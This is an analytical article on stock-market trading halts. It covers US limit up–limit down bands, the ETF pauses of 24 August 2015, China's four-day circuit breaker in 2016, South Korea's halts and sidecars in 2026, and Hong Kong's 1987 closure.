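Under limit up–limit down (LULD), trades in a stock must stay inside a price band that follows its recent price, and trading pauses if the price gets stuck at the edge. LULD replaced a cruder rule introduced after the flash crash of 2010. Starting that June, according to the SEC, exchanges paused a stock for five minutes if its price moved sharply within five minutes. Because that rule acted only after trades at extreme prices had happened, one mistyped order could pause a stock. The LULD band prevents such trades. In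 *Limit Up-Limit Down Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) write that the new rule was meant to reduce mistaken trades and the number of pauses. LULD began as a pilot in 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in April 2019, according to the LULD Plan's website.

### How a pause starts and ends

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the text of the rule. The exchanges' shared data processor calculates a stock's reference price by averaging the prices of its trades over the previous five minutes. The price band extends a set percentage above and below the reference price. With a reference price of $40 and a 5% band, the stock can trade between $38 and $42.

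The processor updates the average continuously but moves the band only when the average has changed by at least 1%, and it keeps each new reference price for at least 30 seconds. If the average falls to $39.50, the band moves to about $37.53 to $41.48.

Since the band follows the price, a slow fall doesn't cause a pause. If the $40 stock drops steadily to $36 over ten minutes, its five-minute average is then about $37 and the lower edge of the band is a little above $35, so the stock has lost 10% without reaching the edge. A drop from $40 to $38 within a few seconds would reach it. In this respect LULD is more like the volatility trigger that Lera and colleagues proposed for whole markets than the 7% rule.

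The width of the band depends on the type of stock and its previous closing price.

| Previous close | Tier 1: S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks, and the more heavily traded funds | Tier 2: other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, except for Tier 2 stocks priced above $3. A leveraged fund aims to return a multiple of an index's daily return, and its bands are widened by that same multiple.

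Trading pauses only if a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, which gives buyers time to show that the price has fallen far enough. If sellers push the $40 stock down until the lowest offer is $38, and nobody is bidding that much, the stock enters a limit state. It can still trade at $38. If buyers take every share offered at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues and the processor calculates a new band. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock must declare a pause, and trading in it stops on every exchange and private venue.

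The pause lasts at least five minutes. Traders can send orders and see other people's, but nothing executes. The listing exchange then tries to reopen the stock with an auction, for which it sets a price range called a collar. If the waiting orders would match outside the collar, the exchange extends the auction so that more orders can arrive. The processor publishes the collar and the number of extensions. Trading resumes only when the exchange reports a reopening price, so the rule sets a minimum length and no maximum. If a stock is still paused in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange skips the reopening and goes straight to the closing auction.

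The new band centres on the reopening price. If the auction sets a price of $36, the stock can trade between $34.20 and $37.80. The stock can pause again a minute later, whereas a Level 1 halt can happen only once a day.

Almost all of this is mechanical. The exception is a "straddle state", in which buyers bid less than the lower edge, say $37.90, while the lowest offer is still inside the band at $38.20. Little or no trading may take place, but the conditions for a limit state aren't met. The listing exchange may then declare a pause if it judges trading to be abnormal. The SEC approved the exchanges' twelfth amendment in January 2017. According to the SEC, the exchanges reported when they filed it that none of them had ever declared such a pause. They nevertheless asked to keep the power.

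### The morning of 24 August 2015

The rule's hardest test came on Monday, August 24, 2015, when share prices fell sharply before the market opened and index futures hit their 5% overnight floor. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a report by SEC staff, describes what happened, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary. The largest S&P 500 fund opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded at least 10% below Friday's close.

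Few people were ready to buy. In the opening minutes, the number of shares quoted near the best prices was below normal by more than 70% for the largest companies and more than 90% for exchange-traded products. Trading volume in both was several times its usual level.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not operate, because the official S&P 500 fell only 5.2%. The index's supplier used prices from each stock's listing exchange, and many New York Stock Exchange stocks opened late that morning, so for several minutes the index still used Friday's closing prices for them. SEC staff calculated that the largest fund's holdings had fallen 8% at current trade prices. An up-to-date index would probably have triggered a Level 1 halt and stopped all trading at once, but the market had to rely on separate pauses instead.

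According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the SEC found that 1,058 of the 1,278 pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them exchange-traded funds (ETFs), and 220 were in other securities. Those 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

An ETF holds a basket of stocks, and its shares trade on an exchange. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because dealers trade on the difference. If the fund is cheaper, they buy it and sell the stocks. They can do this only if they know what each stock is worth. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists, and by 9:45, 86%. The stocks it had not yet opened were trading on other exchanges, but a price from a few small trades is a poor guide to what a large order would fetch,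 and each pause left dealers with one fewer price.

Suppose a fund holds a hundred stocks in equal amounts and forty have no reliable price. If a dealer guesses that those forty have all fallen by between 5% and 15%, the fund's value is uncertain by four percentage points. A dealer who usually quotes buying and selling prices a few cents apart will bid several percent lower for protection, or stop bidding. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, said a year later that dealers can value a fund reliably only when the market for its holdings works smoothly, according to Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016).

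A fund of Japanese stocks sold by the ETF company WisdomTree traded in an orderly way that morning, although the Tokyo market was shut. Dealers could estimate the fund's value from clear closing prices for every holding. Several of its peers with American holdings traded less smoothly, which WisdomTree blames on many repeated pauses in the stocks. Stocks may be easier to price when their market is fully closed than when trading in some of them keeps stopping and restarting.

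WisdomTree has a commercial reason to blame the trading rules, though. The pauses in stocks can't have been the main problem, because there were at most 220 of them and the SEC staff's sample included more than 4,000 companies. Late openings affected far more of the large stocks that funds hold, but they don't explain everything either. The biggest Nasdaq-100 fund was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq stock had opened on time.

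Gerig and Murphy (2016), two SEC economists, looked for other explanations in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. They compared 926 funds, of which 231 paused. They ranked the funds by how far their trading volume that morning exceeded its usual level, and found that funds in the top quarter were seven times as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter. The ratio was five when they ranked funds by the drop in waiting orders, and 21 when they ranked them by how closely they normally moved with the S&P 500, the strongest predictor. This may be because investors who want to get out of American shares quickly tend to sell funds that closely follow the index.

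A fund's size, normal trading volume and normal depth of waiting orders made no consistent difference to how safe it was that day.

These results suggest that the extreme prices came more from a rush of orders and a shortage of buyers than from a general agreement that the funds were worth less. A pause should help most in those conditions, by Greenwald and Stein's argument. But their argument also requires a good reopening, and many funds did not get one.

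### Funds that paused again and again

One fund of low-volatility S&P 500 stocks paused 35 seconds after the market opened. It reopened at 9:36:00, paused at 9:36:15, reopened at 9:42:00 and paused again at 9:42:15. A limit state lasts 15 seconds, so the fund must have reached the edge of its band as soon as it reopened, both times. It traded for a total of 30 seconds between its first pause and 9:48.

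A bad reopening price can cause this by itself. If a fund's holdings are worth $38 but few people send orders during the pause, a handful of anxious sellers may reopen it at $30. The band then centres on $30 and, at the double width that applied before 9:45, runs from $27 to $33. Buyers willing to pay $37 can bid no more than $33, and nobody wants to sell at that price. After 15 seconds the fund pauses again, this time on the way up, which delays the correction of the bad price.

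Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reported the SEC's finding that 60% of the pauses on the morning of August 24, 2015 came while prices were rising from their lows. Most of the pauses therefore seem to have delayed a recovery.

The bands also gave less protection at the opening than their width suggests. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, and only one of them paused. The first band of the day centres on the opening price rather than the previous close. In 2015, a large stock that opened 12% down could lose another 10% and stay inside its band, 20.8% below the previous close. If the price then recovered from the edge of the band within 15 seconds, trading did not pause.

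### Repairing the restart

The ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, concluded that the bands and pauses had worked but that reopening was "quite a different story". It noted that the heads of two exchange groups also blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. The fund industry had an obvious interest in blaming the rules. The exchange executives' agreement carries more weight because they had less reason to criticise rules that their own companies ran.

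BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest ETF managers, pressed the SEC for changes in a letter the following March. NYSE proposed extending a pause when orders were badly out of balance and making all exchanges reopen stocks in the same way. The exchanges then made several changes:

- **A better opening reference price.** If a stock opened without a trade, the old rule used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, as Global X, another ETF company, explains. That could be far from any sensible price. With a bid of $20 and an offer of $44, the midpoint is $32, and a stock worth $40 would hit its upper edge immediately. Amendment 10 changed the method, and the plan now uses the previous day's close in such cases.
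- **No trading without a band.** Before Amendment 12, a stock could sometimes resume trading before the processor had published a new band for it. Now every venue must wait for one.
- **Auctions that can be extended.** The exchanges adopted standard automated reopenings with collars, so a few orders at extreme prices can no longer set the reopening price on their own.
- **Narrower bands at the opening.** In 2015 all bands were twice their normal width until 9:45. Amendment 18 ended this in February 2020, two weeks before the first of that year's market-wide halts.

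According to InvestmentNews' *Stock exchanges heed lessons of Aug. 24, collaborate on fixes*, the first change, a new reference price, had already cut unnecessary pauses by 75% when the exchanges announced their other plans. The figure depends on which pauses count as unnecessary, but it suggests that many had come from a poorly chosen reference price rather than from real turmoil.

The MWCB Working Group found that funds that reopened through extendable auctions in March 2020 were less likely to pause again soon afterwards. The comparison was imperfect, but its result is what one would expect from the failures of 2015, and together they make a stronger case for extendable auctions than either does alone.

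Extending a halt has a drawback, because holders who expect a longer halt have more reason to sell early. Publishing the collar and the number of extensions helps people estimate how long they will have to wait, though not exactly.

The exchanges in the LULD Plan also proposed a 23rd amendment that would move nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, halving the band of a thinly traded fund from 10% to 5%. Under the plan text that the SEC published in June 2026, a fund's tier still depends on how much it trades.

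### What many small halts show

The largest body of evidence comes from Europe. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) covers halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on European Union trading venues. The researchers worked at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps to regulate those venues. European exchanges set their own triggers, measured from either a fixed price, such as the previous close, or the latest trade. A halt usually ends in an auction.

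Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt than before it, and the halts did not prevent prices from adjusting to new information. However, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

The fall in volatility is harder to interpret, because violent price moves tend to die down with or without a halt. Moise came closer to isolating the effect of a pause by comparing American stocks that did and did not pause in early 2020, and also found higher trading costs afterwards. Research on two continents has now found higher costs after a halt, and so has one of the two studies of the market-wide halts, at least in the first minutes. Market makers seem to treat a halt as a sign of danger and charge more for a while afterwards, even if prices have steadied.

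LULD's phased start allows a cleaner comparison. From April to August 2013, according to Moise and Flaherty, it covered only Tier 1 securities, and only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:30 p.m., so some stocks had bands while others did not, on the same days and in the same market. Like the Working Group, the exchanges were assessing a rule they had written. They say that studies from the pilot, by the exchanges and by SEC economists, showed that the rule dampened volatility, and the SEC accepted this when it made the rule permanent.

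A stock often trades on several exchanges, and in Europe a halt on the main one does not necessarily stop trading on the others. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the other exchanges still dropped drastically and liquidity dried up, because investors were waiting for the price from the main exchange's auction. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

This finding helps explain the morning in August 2015 when stocks that had not opened in New York were formally available on other venues but hard to trade in any quantity. It also weakens one objection to stopping all venues together, as the American rule does. If trading on the remaining venues largely disappears anyway, investors lose less than it seems when those venues are shut too. Selling can still move to related products, such as futures, where no auction is under way.

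Like Greenwald and Stein, the European researchers expect a halt to help more when hurried or mistaken orders have moved the price than when news has. Both kinds of move occur in single stocks every week. A price band treats them the same way, but an auction lets the price settle at a new level after news and return to the old one after a mistake.

### When thin trading sets off the trigger

A band measures how far the price has moved, which depends on the size of the orders and how many people are there to fill them. For example, on 14 September 2026 the Korea Exchange opened an after-hours market from 4 to 8 p.m. Its safeguard, a volatility interruption, stops trading in a stock for two minutes and then collects orders for an auction at a single price. The Korea JoongAng Daily reported 1,637 interruptions in those four hours, compared with 400 in that day's entire regular session.

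The evening session produced 80% of the exchange's interruptions but only about 6.6% of the day's trading value. It covered roughly 2,700 stocks, with an average of less than $500,000 of trading in each. So few orders were waiting in each stock that even a small order could move the price enough to trigger an interruption. Nextrade, a rival evening market, handled the same total value but has offered only about 600 stocks.

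The market as a whole was calmer in the evening than during the day. Price volatility was 2.9% for stocks on the main Kospi market, compared with 4.1% during the day, and it was also lower for the smaller companies on the Kosdaq. Some stocks swung widely, a few by more than 32% between their high and low. But interruptions rose fourfold while average volatility fell, so the number of triggers was a misleading measure of market stress. Small investors did 93% of the trading on this first night, and the number of interruptions may fall as professional firms join.

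An auction also works poorly in a thin market. Two minutes may be enough to gather orders for a large stock at midday, but a small stock at 7 p.m. may attract hardly any. The stock can then reopen at another poor price, as the American funds did in 2015.

American exchanges left automatic pauses out of their overnight session because they expected too few orders for a useful reopening auction. They estimated from a private overnight venue's data that the session's 20% bands would affect about one security a day on average, and none in the S&P 500. That estimate is probably a little low, since the venue already rejected orders more than 20% from the last price. Bands this wide will interrupt far less trading than Korea's safeguard, but they will let through a 15% drop caused by one careless order.

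The exchanges expect to propose bands in 2027 that move with the price and may also be narrower. Korea's first night suggests that if they also add automatic pauses, they will need to base the width on how many people trade at night rather than copy the daytime rule.

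## China in 2016 and South Korea in 2026

The recent US halts show only how traders behave before a 15-minute pause. In January 2016, China introduced a rule with thresholds for a short halt and for closing the market for the day that were only two percentage points apart. The rule lasted four trading days. South Korea has had a market-wide circuit breaker since 1998, and its exchange halted the main stock market on 11 days in 2026, more than twice as many as in the entire US record.

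### Four trading days in China

China's CSI 300, an index that represents about 70% of the stock market's value, fell 45% between June and August 2015. That September, the China Securities Regulatory Commission asked for public comments on a market-wide circuit breaker, and in December it announced the final rule. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move up or down from the index's previous close would halt trading in stocks and index futures for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

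The index reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
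| Minutes of trading, out of a normal 240 | about 138 | about 13 |

The Chinese market opens at 9:30 and breaks for lunch from 11:30 to 1:00, so on both days the first halt came 12 minutes after a session started. By the end of 7 January, Chinese stocks had lost more than 10% of their value since the rule began. Regulators suspended the rule, effective the next day, to "smooth" trading.

At least part of the decline probably had causes other than the circuit breaker, since the yuan was weakening that week and Chinese shares kept falling later in January with no circuit breaker in force. Many commentators nevertheless blamed the circuit breaker. Jian and colleagues tend to agree, because prices had been fairly stable from October to December and, in their view, there was no major economic news in those four days. It is harder to determine whether the rule made the decline faster.

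Ordinary volatility can't easily explain how quickly the index went from 5% down to 7% down. If prices typically move 3% in a day, they move about 0.5% in six minutes and 0.2% in one minute. The index lost roughly two more percentage points in about six minutes of trading on 4 January and in about one minute on 7 January. Holders may have rushed to sell before the market closed, or sell orders may have built up during the halt and arrived together when trading resumed. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

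### Signs of a rush to sell

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices and quotes for Chinese index futures from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016. They tested whether the chance that the next price move would be downward, the market's ordinary volatility, and the chance of a price jump changed as the index fell towards a threshold. A jump is a sudden move too large to be part of a market's normal variation. For example, a price that stands still for most of a minute and then suddenly drops 0.6% has jumped, but one that loses the same amount by slipping 0.01% every second has not.

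Ordinary volatility and the chance of a downward move both stayed about the same near the threshold. But price jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely, even after the researchers controlled for liquidity, volatility and the latest price change. This fits the sudden chains of sales in the break-even calculation.

The Chinese study also has a comparison that most studies of the magnet effect lack. In a period without a circuit breaker, the index moved far enough that the rule would have halted trading. Getting closer to that level had no significant effect on the chance of a jump. This comparison makes the study more convincing than the American ones.

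The comparison still rests on only two days on which trading halted. The data cover thousands of seconds, but anything unusual about either day would affect all of that day's observations. Finding a significant effect in one period and none in another is also weaker evidence than showing that the two effects differ.

Order records also suggest a rush. As a halt approached in China, traders' demand to trade immediately rose significantly, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly. Sellers hurried, as one would expect when the next threshold closes the market for the day. The American evidence looks different, since buyers cancelled bids in 1997 and traders held back from aggressive orders in March 2020.

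Most mainland Chinese stocks could rise or fall by at most 10% a day. In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li (2020) found further evidence of the magnet effect in the few that rose to this limit even while the market collapsed. Their prices accelerated more towards the limit when a market-wide halt was more likely. By one measure of how near the index was to the threshold for a halt, this effect was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of the threshold.

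Fear of being shut out for the day explains this result better than panic about the market does. That fear gives buyers as much reason to hurry as sellers, whereas panic should push prices down. But the result comes from a small group of stocks, and companies whose shares soar during a crash may have had good news of their own.

### Thresholds, price limits and small investors

The worst feature of China's rule was probably the two-point gap between its thresholds. Suppose again that prices typically move 3% in a day and follow a random walk. An index that resumes trading 5% down early in the day, as on 7 January, has about a 48% chance of falling to 7% down before the close. If the second threshold were six points below the first, as in the United States, the chance would be about 3%.

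In the break-even example, nobody would sell early if the chance of closure were 3%. At 48%, four of the six holders would sell at once, and their sales would raise the chance enough to make the other two sell. This would happen in the minutes after the market reopened, when the Chinese index fell fastest.

Investors also learned from 4 January, when a 15-minute halt led to a closure within minutes of the reopening. A holder on 7 January therefore had good reason to treat the 5% threshold as the start of a closure and to sell before the market reached it. The American halts of 2020 were more reassuring, because trading resumed each time and continued for the rest of the day. An SEC advisory subcommittee cited China in asking for a 10% American threshold, but the second step of China's rule was much more dangerous than the American one.

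Regulators suspended the whole rule, so they never tested which of the two remaining explanations was right: that the thresholds were too close together, or that a market-wide halt was wrong for China altogether. They could have tested the first by moving the second threshold to 10% or 12%, or by replacing the closure with another short halt.

The daily limits on single stocks may have added to the pressure. If stocks making up 40% of the index have fallen 10% and can't trade any lower, while the rest are down 5%, the index is down 7%. Investors who need cash will struggle to sell the stocks that have hit their limit, because few people will buy at a price that looks too high. They sell the other 60% instead, which pushes the index down further. The limits also weakened the case for the circuit breaker, since an index can't lose more than 10% in a day if none of its stocks can.

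Small investors do most of the trading in mainland Chinese shares, and their inexperience with halts could be another cause. The evidence for this is thin, because the futures data record prices and quantities but not who traded, and professional investors had no more practice with the new rule than anyone else. South Korea is another reason for caution about this explanation. It also has many small investors, but in October 2026 an analyst at the brokerage Kiwoom Securities identified foreign investors' heavy selling of chipmakers as the main force behind that market's plunge, according to OhmyNews' *코스피, 2개월 만에 매수 사이드카 발동… '외국인' 돌아올까*.

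### Eleven halts in South Korea

The Korean circuit breaker follows the KOSPI, the index of the country's main stock market. *“4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카* (문, 2026), a report for the newspaper Herald Economy, explains the rule. When the index stays at least 8% below its previous close for one minute, the Korea Exchange halts trading for 20 minutes. The exchange then collects orders for 10 minutes and executes them at a single price, so continuous trading stops for half an hour. *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (UA.News, 2026) notes further thresholds at 15% and 20%. Only the 20% fall closes the market for the day.

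During the first 20 minutes of the halt, the exchange accepts cancellations but no new orders, according to the Segye Ilbo report *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개*. By Greenwald and Stein's argument, most of the benefit should come from the last 10 minutes, when traders can place new orders and again show how much they want to buy.

Newspapers disagreed about the number of halts in 2026. Their counts were consistent into July. NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동* (2026) called 23 June the fourth, The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) called 26 June the fifth, and CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers* (2026) called 7 July the sixth. The Korea Times counted the halt on 13 July as the seventh. But press reports also called 28 July the seventh, and from then on some counts were one too low. The Korea Times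 called 29 July the eighth, and its *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called 6 November the tenth.

The exchange counted the 29 July halt as the ninth of the year and the 15th since 1998, and the 6 November halt as the 11th of the year and the 17th since 1998. The year's total was still 11 on 23 November, according to *코스피 사이드카 102회 발동, 30년 만에 기록적 변동성 장세*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. No later fall up to 4 December seems to have been large enough to trigger another halt. The KOSPI closed down 5.01% on 4 December, as 세계일보's *'검은 금요일' 코스피, 5% 급락…7거래일만에 상승세 꺾여* reported, and was never down more than 5.28% that day.

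The first two halts of the year came before June. The third came shortly after the opening on 8 June, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Most of the gaps in the table are there because many news reports appeared within minutes of a halt, before the day's close.

| Halt of the year | Date | Trading halted, Seoul time | KOSPI at the close | Afterwards |
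|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 8 June | Shortly after the opening | | |
| 4th | 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | about −10% | Rebounded to 9,000 within two days |
| 5th | 26 June | about 12:10 p.m. | between −5% and −6% | |
| 6th | 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | | |
| 7th | 13 July | about 1:28 p.m. | | |
| 8th | 28 July | | −10.84% | −5.98% the next day |
| 9th | 29 July | 12:32 p.m. | −5.98% | +17.9% on 31 July |
| 10th | 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | −7.57% | about +3.8% over two trading days |
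| 11th | 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | −6.02% | |

김's *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커* (2026) gives the two closes in June, and a headline in HeadTopics' *코스피 5,275선 회복, 연말 반등세 전망과 주요 리스크 분석* (2026) gives the close on 6 November. The rise after 15 October follows from the closing values for that day and 20 October, because a 3.73% fall on the 20th took the index back to within two points of its close on the 15th.

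Of the six index closes in the table, four were above the 8% line and two were below it. Six coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about two times in three, so the closes don't show that the halts either calmed the market or sped up its fall.

Korea avoided China's rapid move from a halt to a closure. The largest closing loss in the table, 10.84% on 28 July, was more than four percentage points short of the 15% threshold, and crossing that threshold would have brought only another temporary halt. This fits the view that China's thresholds were too close together, but traders in Korea also had much more experience of halts, and the Korean rule included a 10-minute auction. Two countries aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

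The halt on 6 November shows how an index can appear to fall quickly towards its threshold for a technical reason. Two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, made up about 46% of the market's value around that time. According to HeadTopics' *코스피 5000선 붕괴…8% 폭락에 서킷브레이커 발동*, trading in both paused for two minutes when the market opened, while the index was down about 2%. When the pauses ended, heavy selling almost immediately took the index's loss past 8%.

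Out-of-date prices may have caused the sudden drop, as with the S&P 500 in August 2015. If the index was still using the previous day's closing prices for Samsung and SK hynix, and both resumed trading 11% lower, that alone would have lowered the index by about five percentage points. Both stocks did fall by roughly 11% during the morning. So most of the drop may have been a delayed update of two prices, and a researcher who saw only the index could mistake it for a magnet effect.

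### Sidecars

The Korea Exchange also has a milder and much more common safeguard called a sidecar. It suspends program trading (computer-driven orders for whole baskets of stocks) in one direction for five minutes while other trading continues. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, explains that the exchange introduced it in 1996 to keep sharp moves in futures from spreading to stocks. On the main market, it takes effect when KOSPI 200 futures have moved at least 5% and stayed there for one minute. It suspends program sales after a fall and program purchases after a rise. On the Kosdaq, the market for smaller companies, futures must move 6% and the index itself 3%.

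The main market's previous record for one year was 26 sidecars, set during the financial crisis of 2008. In 2026 it had 43 by 29 July and 64 by 4 December, plus 42 on the Kosdaq. In July, the main market had a sidecar on 14 of the first 20 trading days. Of its first 62 sidecars that year, 29 suspended purchases after rises and 33 suspended sales after falls.

Critics told Lee that information and unfilled orders build up during the five minutes, then hit the market all at once when program trading resumes. They also said that five minutes is too short to change investors' minds, and that the trigger may itself create a magnet effect.

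Orders might flood back after a sidecar if the gap between futures and share prices widens during the halt. Suppose futures prices imply a basket of Korean stocks is worth 95 million won, while the basket still sells for 97 million. Program traders can profit by selling the basket and buying futures, which pulls share prices down. A sidecar stops them for five minutes. If futures fall to 93 million in that time, and ordinary selling takes the basket to 96 million, the gap grows from 2 million to 3 million, and program traders have more reason to sell than before. If futures instead recover to 96 million, matching the basket, program traders no longer profit from selling it and the orders don't flood back.

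So a sidecar, like a longer halt, should help more against a brief overreaction than against real news. Researchers could check this by comparing how futures prices moved during a sidecar with program sales and share prices just after it ended.

The critics' main examples don't fit their charge well. On 28 and 29 July, share prices dropped early, a sidecar suspended program sales, and prices kept falling until the exchange halted the whole market. UA.News' *South Korea’s Kospi falls 8%; halts triggered on Kospi and Kosdaq* reports that on 15 October the index opened 5.59% down, the sidecar began at 9:07 and the market-wide halt came at 12:38. Orders held back for five minutes are unlikely to explain a fall that was still going more than three hours later. The three days do support the critics' more modest point that a sidecar doesn't stop a broad sell-off.

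Others saw the falls as an overdue correction. The economist Shin Se-don told Lee that "no one said anything when the market was rising abnormally". This is partly right, since a safeguard that prevented every large fall would keep prices too high. But it isn't evidence that sidecars are useful. An overpriced market can still fall more chaotically than necessary. If a sidecar isn't meant to stop a correction, its defenders have to show that it makes one more orderly.

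The record number of sidecars and halts isn't evidence that they made the market more volatile either. The table below gives the number of days on which a random walk would reach each trigger, depending on how much prices typically move in a day.

| Typical daily move | Reaches 5% up or down, the sidecar level | Reaches 8% down, the halt level |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 day in 40 | 1 day in 16,000 |
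| 3% | 1 day in 5 | 1 day in 130 |
| 5% | 5 days in 8 | 1 day in 9 |

If the typical daily move rises from 2% to 5%, sidecars become about 25 times as common, and 8% falls go from almost unheard of to about twice a month. In July 2026, there were sidecars on 14 of 20 trading days and market-wide halts on four. Typical daily moves of a little over 5% would account for most of that count without any magnet effect. Critics could answer that the sidecars and halts helped make daily moves so large, and the counts aren't enough to tell whether they did.

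A fixed trigger that rarely interrupts trading in a calm year can therefore do so often in a volatile one, which is why Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to normal volatility. If the exchange followed this advice, it would have far fewer sidecars in a year like 2026, but someone would have to decide how quickly to widen the trigger as volatility rose.

In Hong Kong, Lee writes, a large stock that moves too far from its price five minutes earlier can keep trading for the next five minutes, but only within a fixed price band. Like limit up–limit down, the rule keeps prices visible. It also applies to all traders, while a sidecar restricts only program traders.

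The United States introduced sidecars in 1988, when many people blamed program trading for the 1987 crash, and abolished them in 1999. According to Lee, they were abolished because the SEC had found that trading halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into prices. HeadTopics gives a related reason, that critics thought sidecars drained liquidity. Both objections apply particularly well to sidecars, because they let futures trade but block the program traders who carry news from futures prices to individual stocks. Share prices therefore become less informative when investors most need the information.

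The SEC kept market-wide halts despite the same finding, even though they stop price discovery altogether for a while. These halts are much rarer than sidecars, stop futures and stocks together, and end in an auction. The sidecar's abolition shows that American regulators came to think it did more harm than good in their market, but it isn't direct evidence about Korea, where the trigger and the mix of traders are different.

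### What a comparison market would add

The order of events on a halt day can't show what the halt caused. When a sidecar at 9:07 is followed by a circuit breaker at 12:38, the sidecar may have worsened the fall, slowed it or had no effect. Strong enough bad news would produce the same sequence in all three cases.

At least two other things could have caused large swings in Korea in October. The Kiwoom analyst calculated that average daily trading had dropped from about 23 trillion won to 17 trillion won in a week, and argued that with fewer orders waiting, even modest sales by foreign investors moved prices a long way. The market also depended heavily on two chipmakers, so doubts about AI spending could lower the index by several percent in minutes.

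The best comparison within Korea is the Kosdaq, the smaller market. In 2026 the exchange halted the main market on eleven days. It halted the Kosdaq on only five, all among those eleven, so the Kosdaq stayed open on the other six. If its prices stabilised while the main market was shut, that would suggest the fall was losing strength anyway. If they fell faster, sellers may have moved there because they couldn't sell on the main market.

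The days on which both markets halted are harder to interpret. On 29 July the Kosdaq halted at 12:19 and the main market 13 minutes later. On 15 October the Kosdaq halted at 12:23 and the main market 15 minutes later. Closing the Kosdaq may have pushed selling into the main market. Alternatively, both markets were falling on the same news, and prices of smaller companies may have reached the threshold first.

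A market abroad could also serve as a comparison. UA.News notes that American funds holding Korean shares may continue to trade while Seoul is halted. The American overnight session planned for December 2026 starts at 11:00 a.m. Seoul time in winter and 10:00 a.m. in summer. Six of the eight Korean halts with a known time fell within those hours, so researchers may be able to follow a Korean fund's price during a future halt. That price would be an imperfect guide, because overnight trading is thin and, as Guillaumie and colleagues found in Europe, may dry up while the main market is halted.

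## Stops decided by people: exchange closures and suspensions

Chinese regulators suspended their circuit breaker after four days, using a power that was not part of the rule. People were deciding when to stop markets long before anyone set a threshold for automatic halts, and they still do. There are detailed records of three such stops.

| | Hong Kong shares, 1987 | US shares, 2001 | London nickel, 2022 |
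|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The exchange's governing committee | The exchanges, with regulators and Wall Street executives | The exchange's senior managers |
| Main reason | Fear of panic, and a backlog of unsettled trades | Terrorist attack | Extreme prices and unpayable debts |
| Length first announced | Four days | One day | At least the rest of the day |
| Actual length | Four trading days | Four trading days | Eight days, including a weekend |
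| Restart | Shares fell 33% that day | The Dow fell about 7% that day | Daily moves limited to 15% |

### Hong Kong closes for a week

Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell about 11% on Monday 19 October 1987. Trading there ended for the day before New York opened and fell 22.6%. Extracts from the Davison Report, the official review of May 1988, describe what happened next. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, the regulator created as a result of the report's recommendations, reprinted the extracts.

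Early on Tuesday the exchange's chairman, Ronald Li, told the government he wanted to suspend trading for the rest of the week. Officials doubted that the closure should last so long. The exchange's committee met at 8:30 a.m. and closed the market for four days anyway. It acted quickly, but it had to rely on a forecast because nobody in Hong Kong had yet traded on the news from New York.

The committee said it feared panic selling, disorder and runs on banks. It also cited a backlog of more than 250,000 unsettled deals, about a week's worth, in a market that was supposed to settle trades within 24 hours. The backlog was an operational problem, and closing gave brokers time to work through it. The committee also cited the brokers' own shortage of cash, a more questionable reason because brokers ran the exchange. The Davison Report found that an inside group had treated the exchange as "a private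 club". It did not find that the committee had closed the market to save its friends, but the review did not set out to investigate that. A minister told Parliament that the review's main task was to recommend changes rather than to allocate blame (Hansard, 1987). The bribery charge that Li faced in January 1988 concerned an allotment of shares, not the closure.

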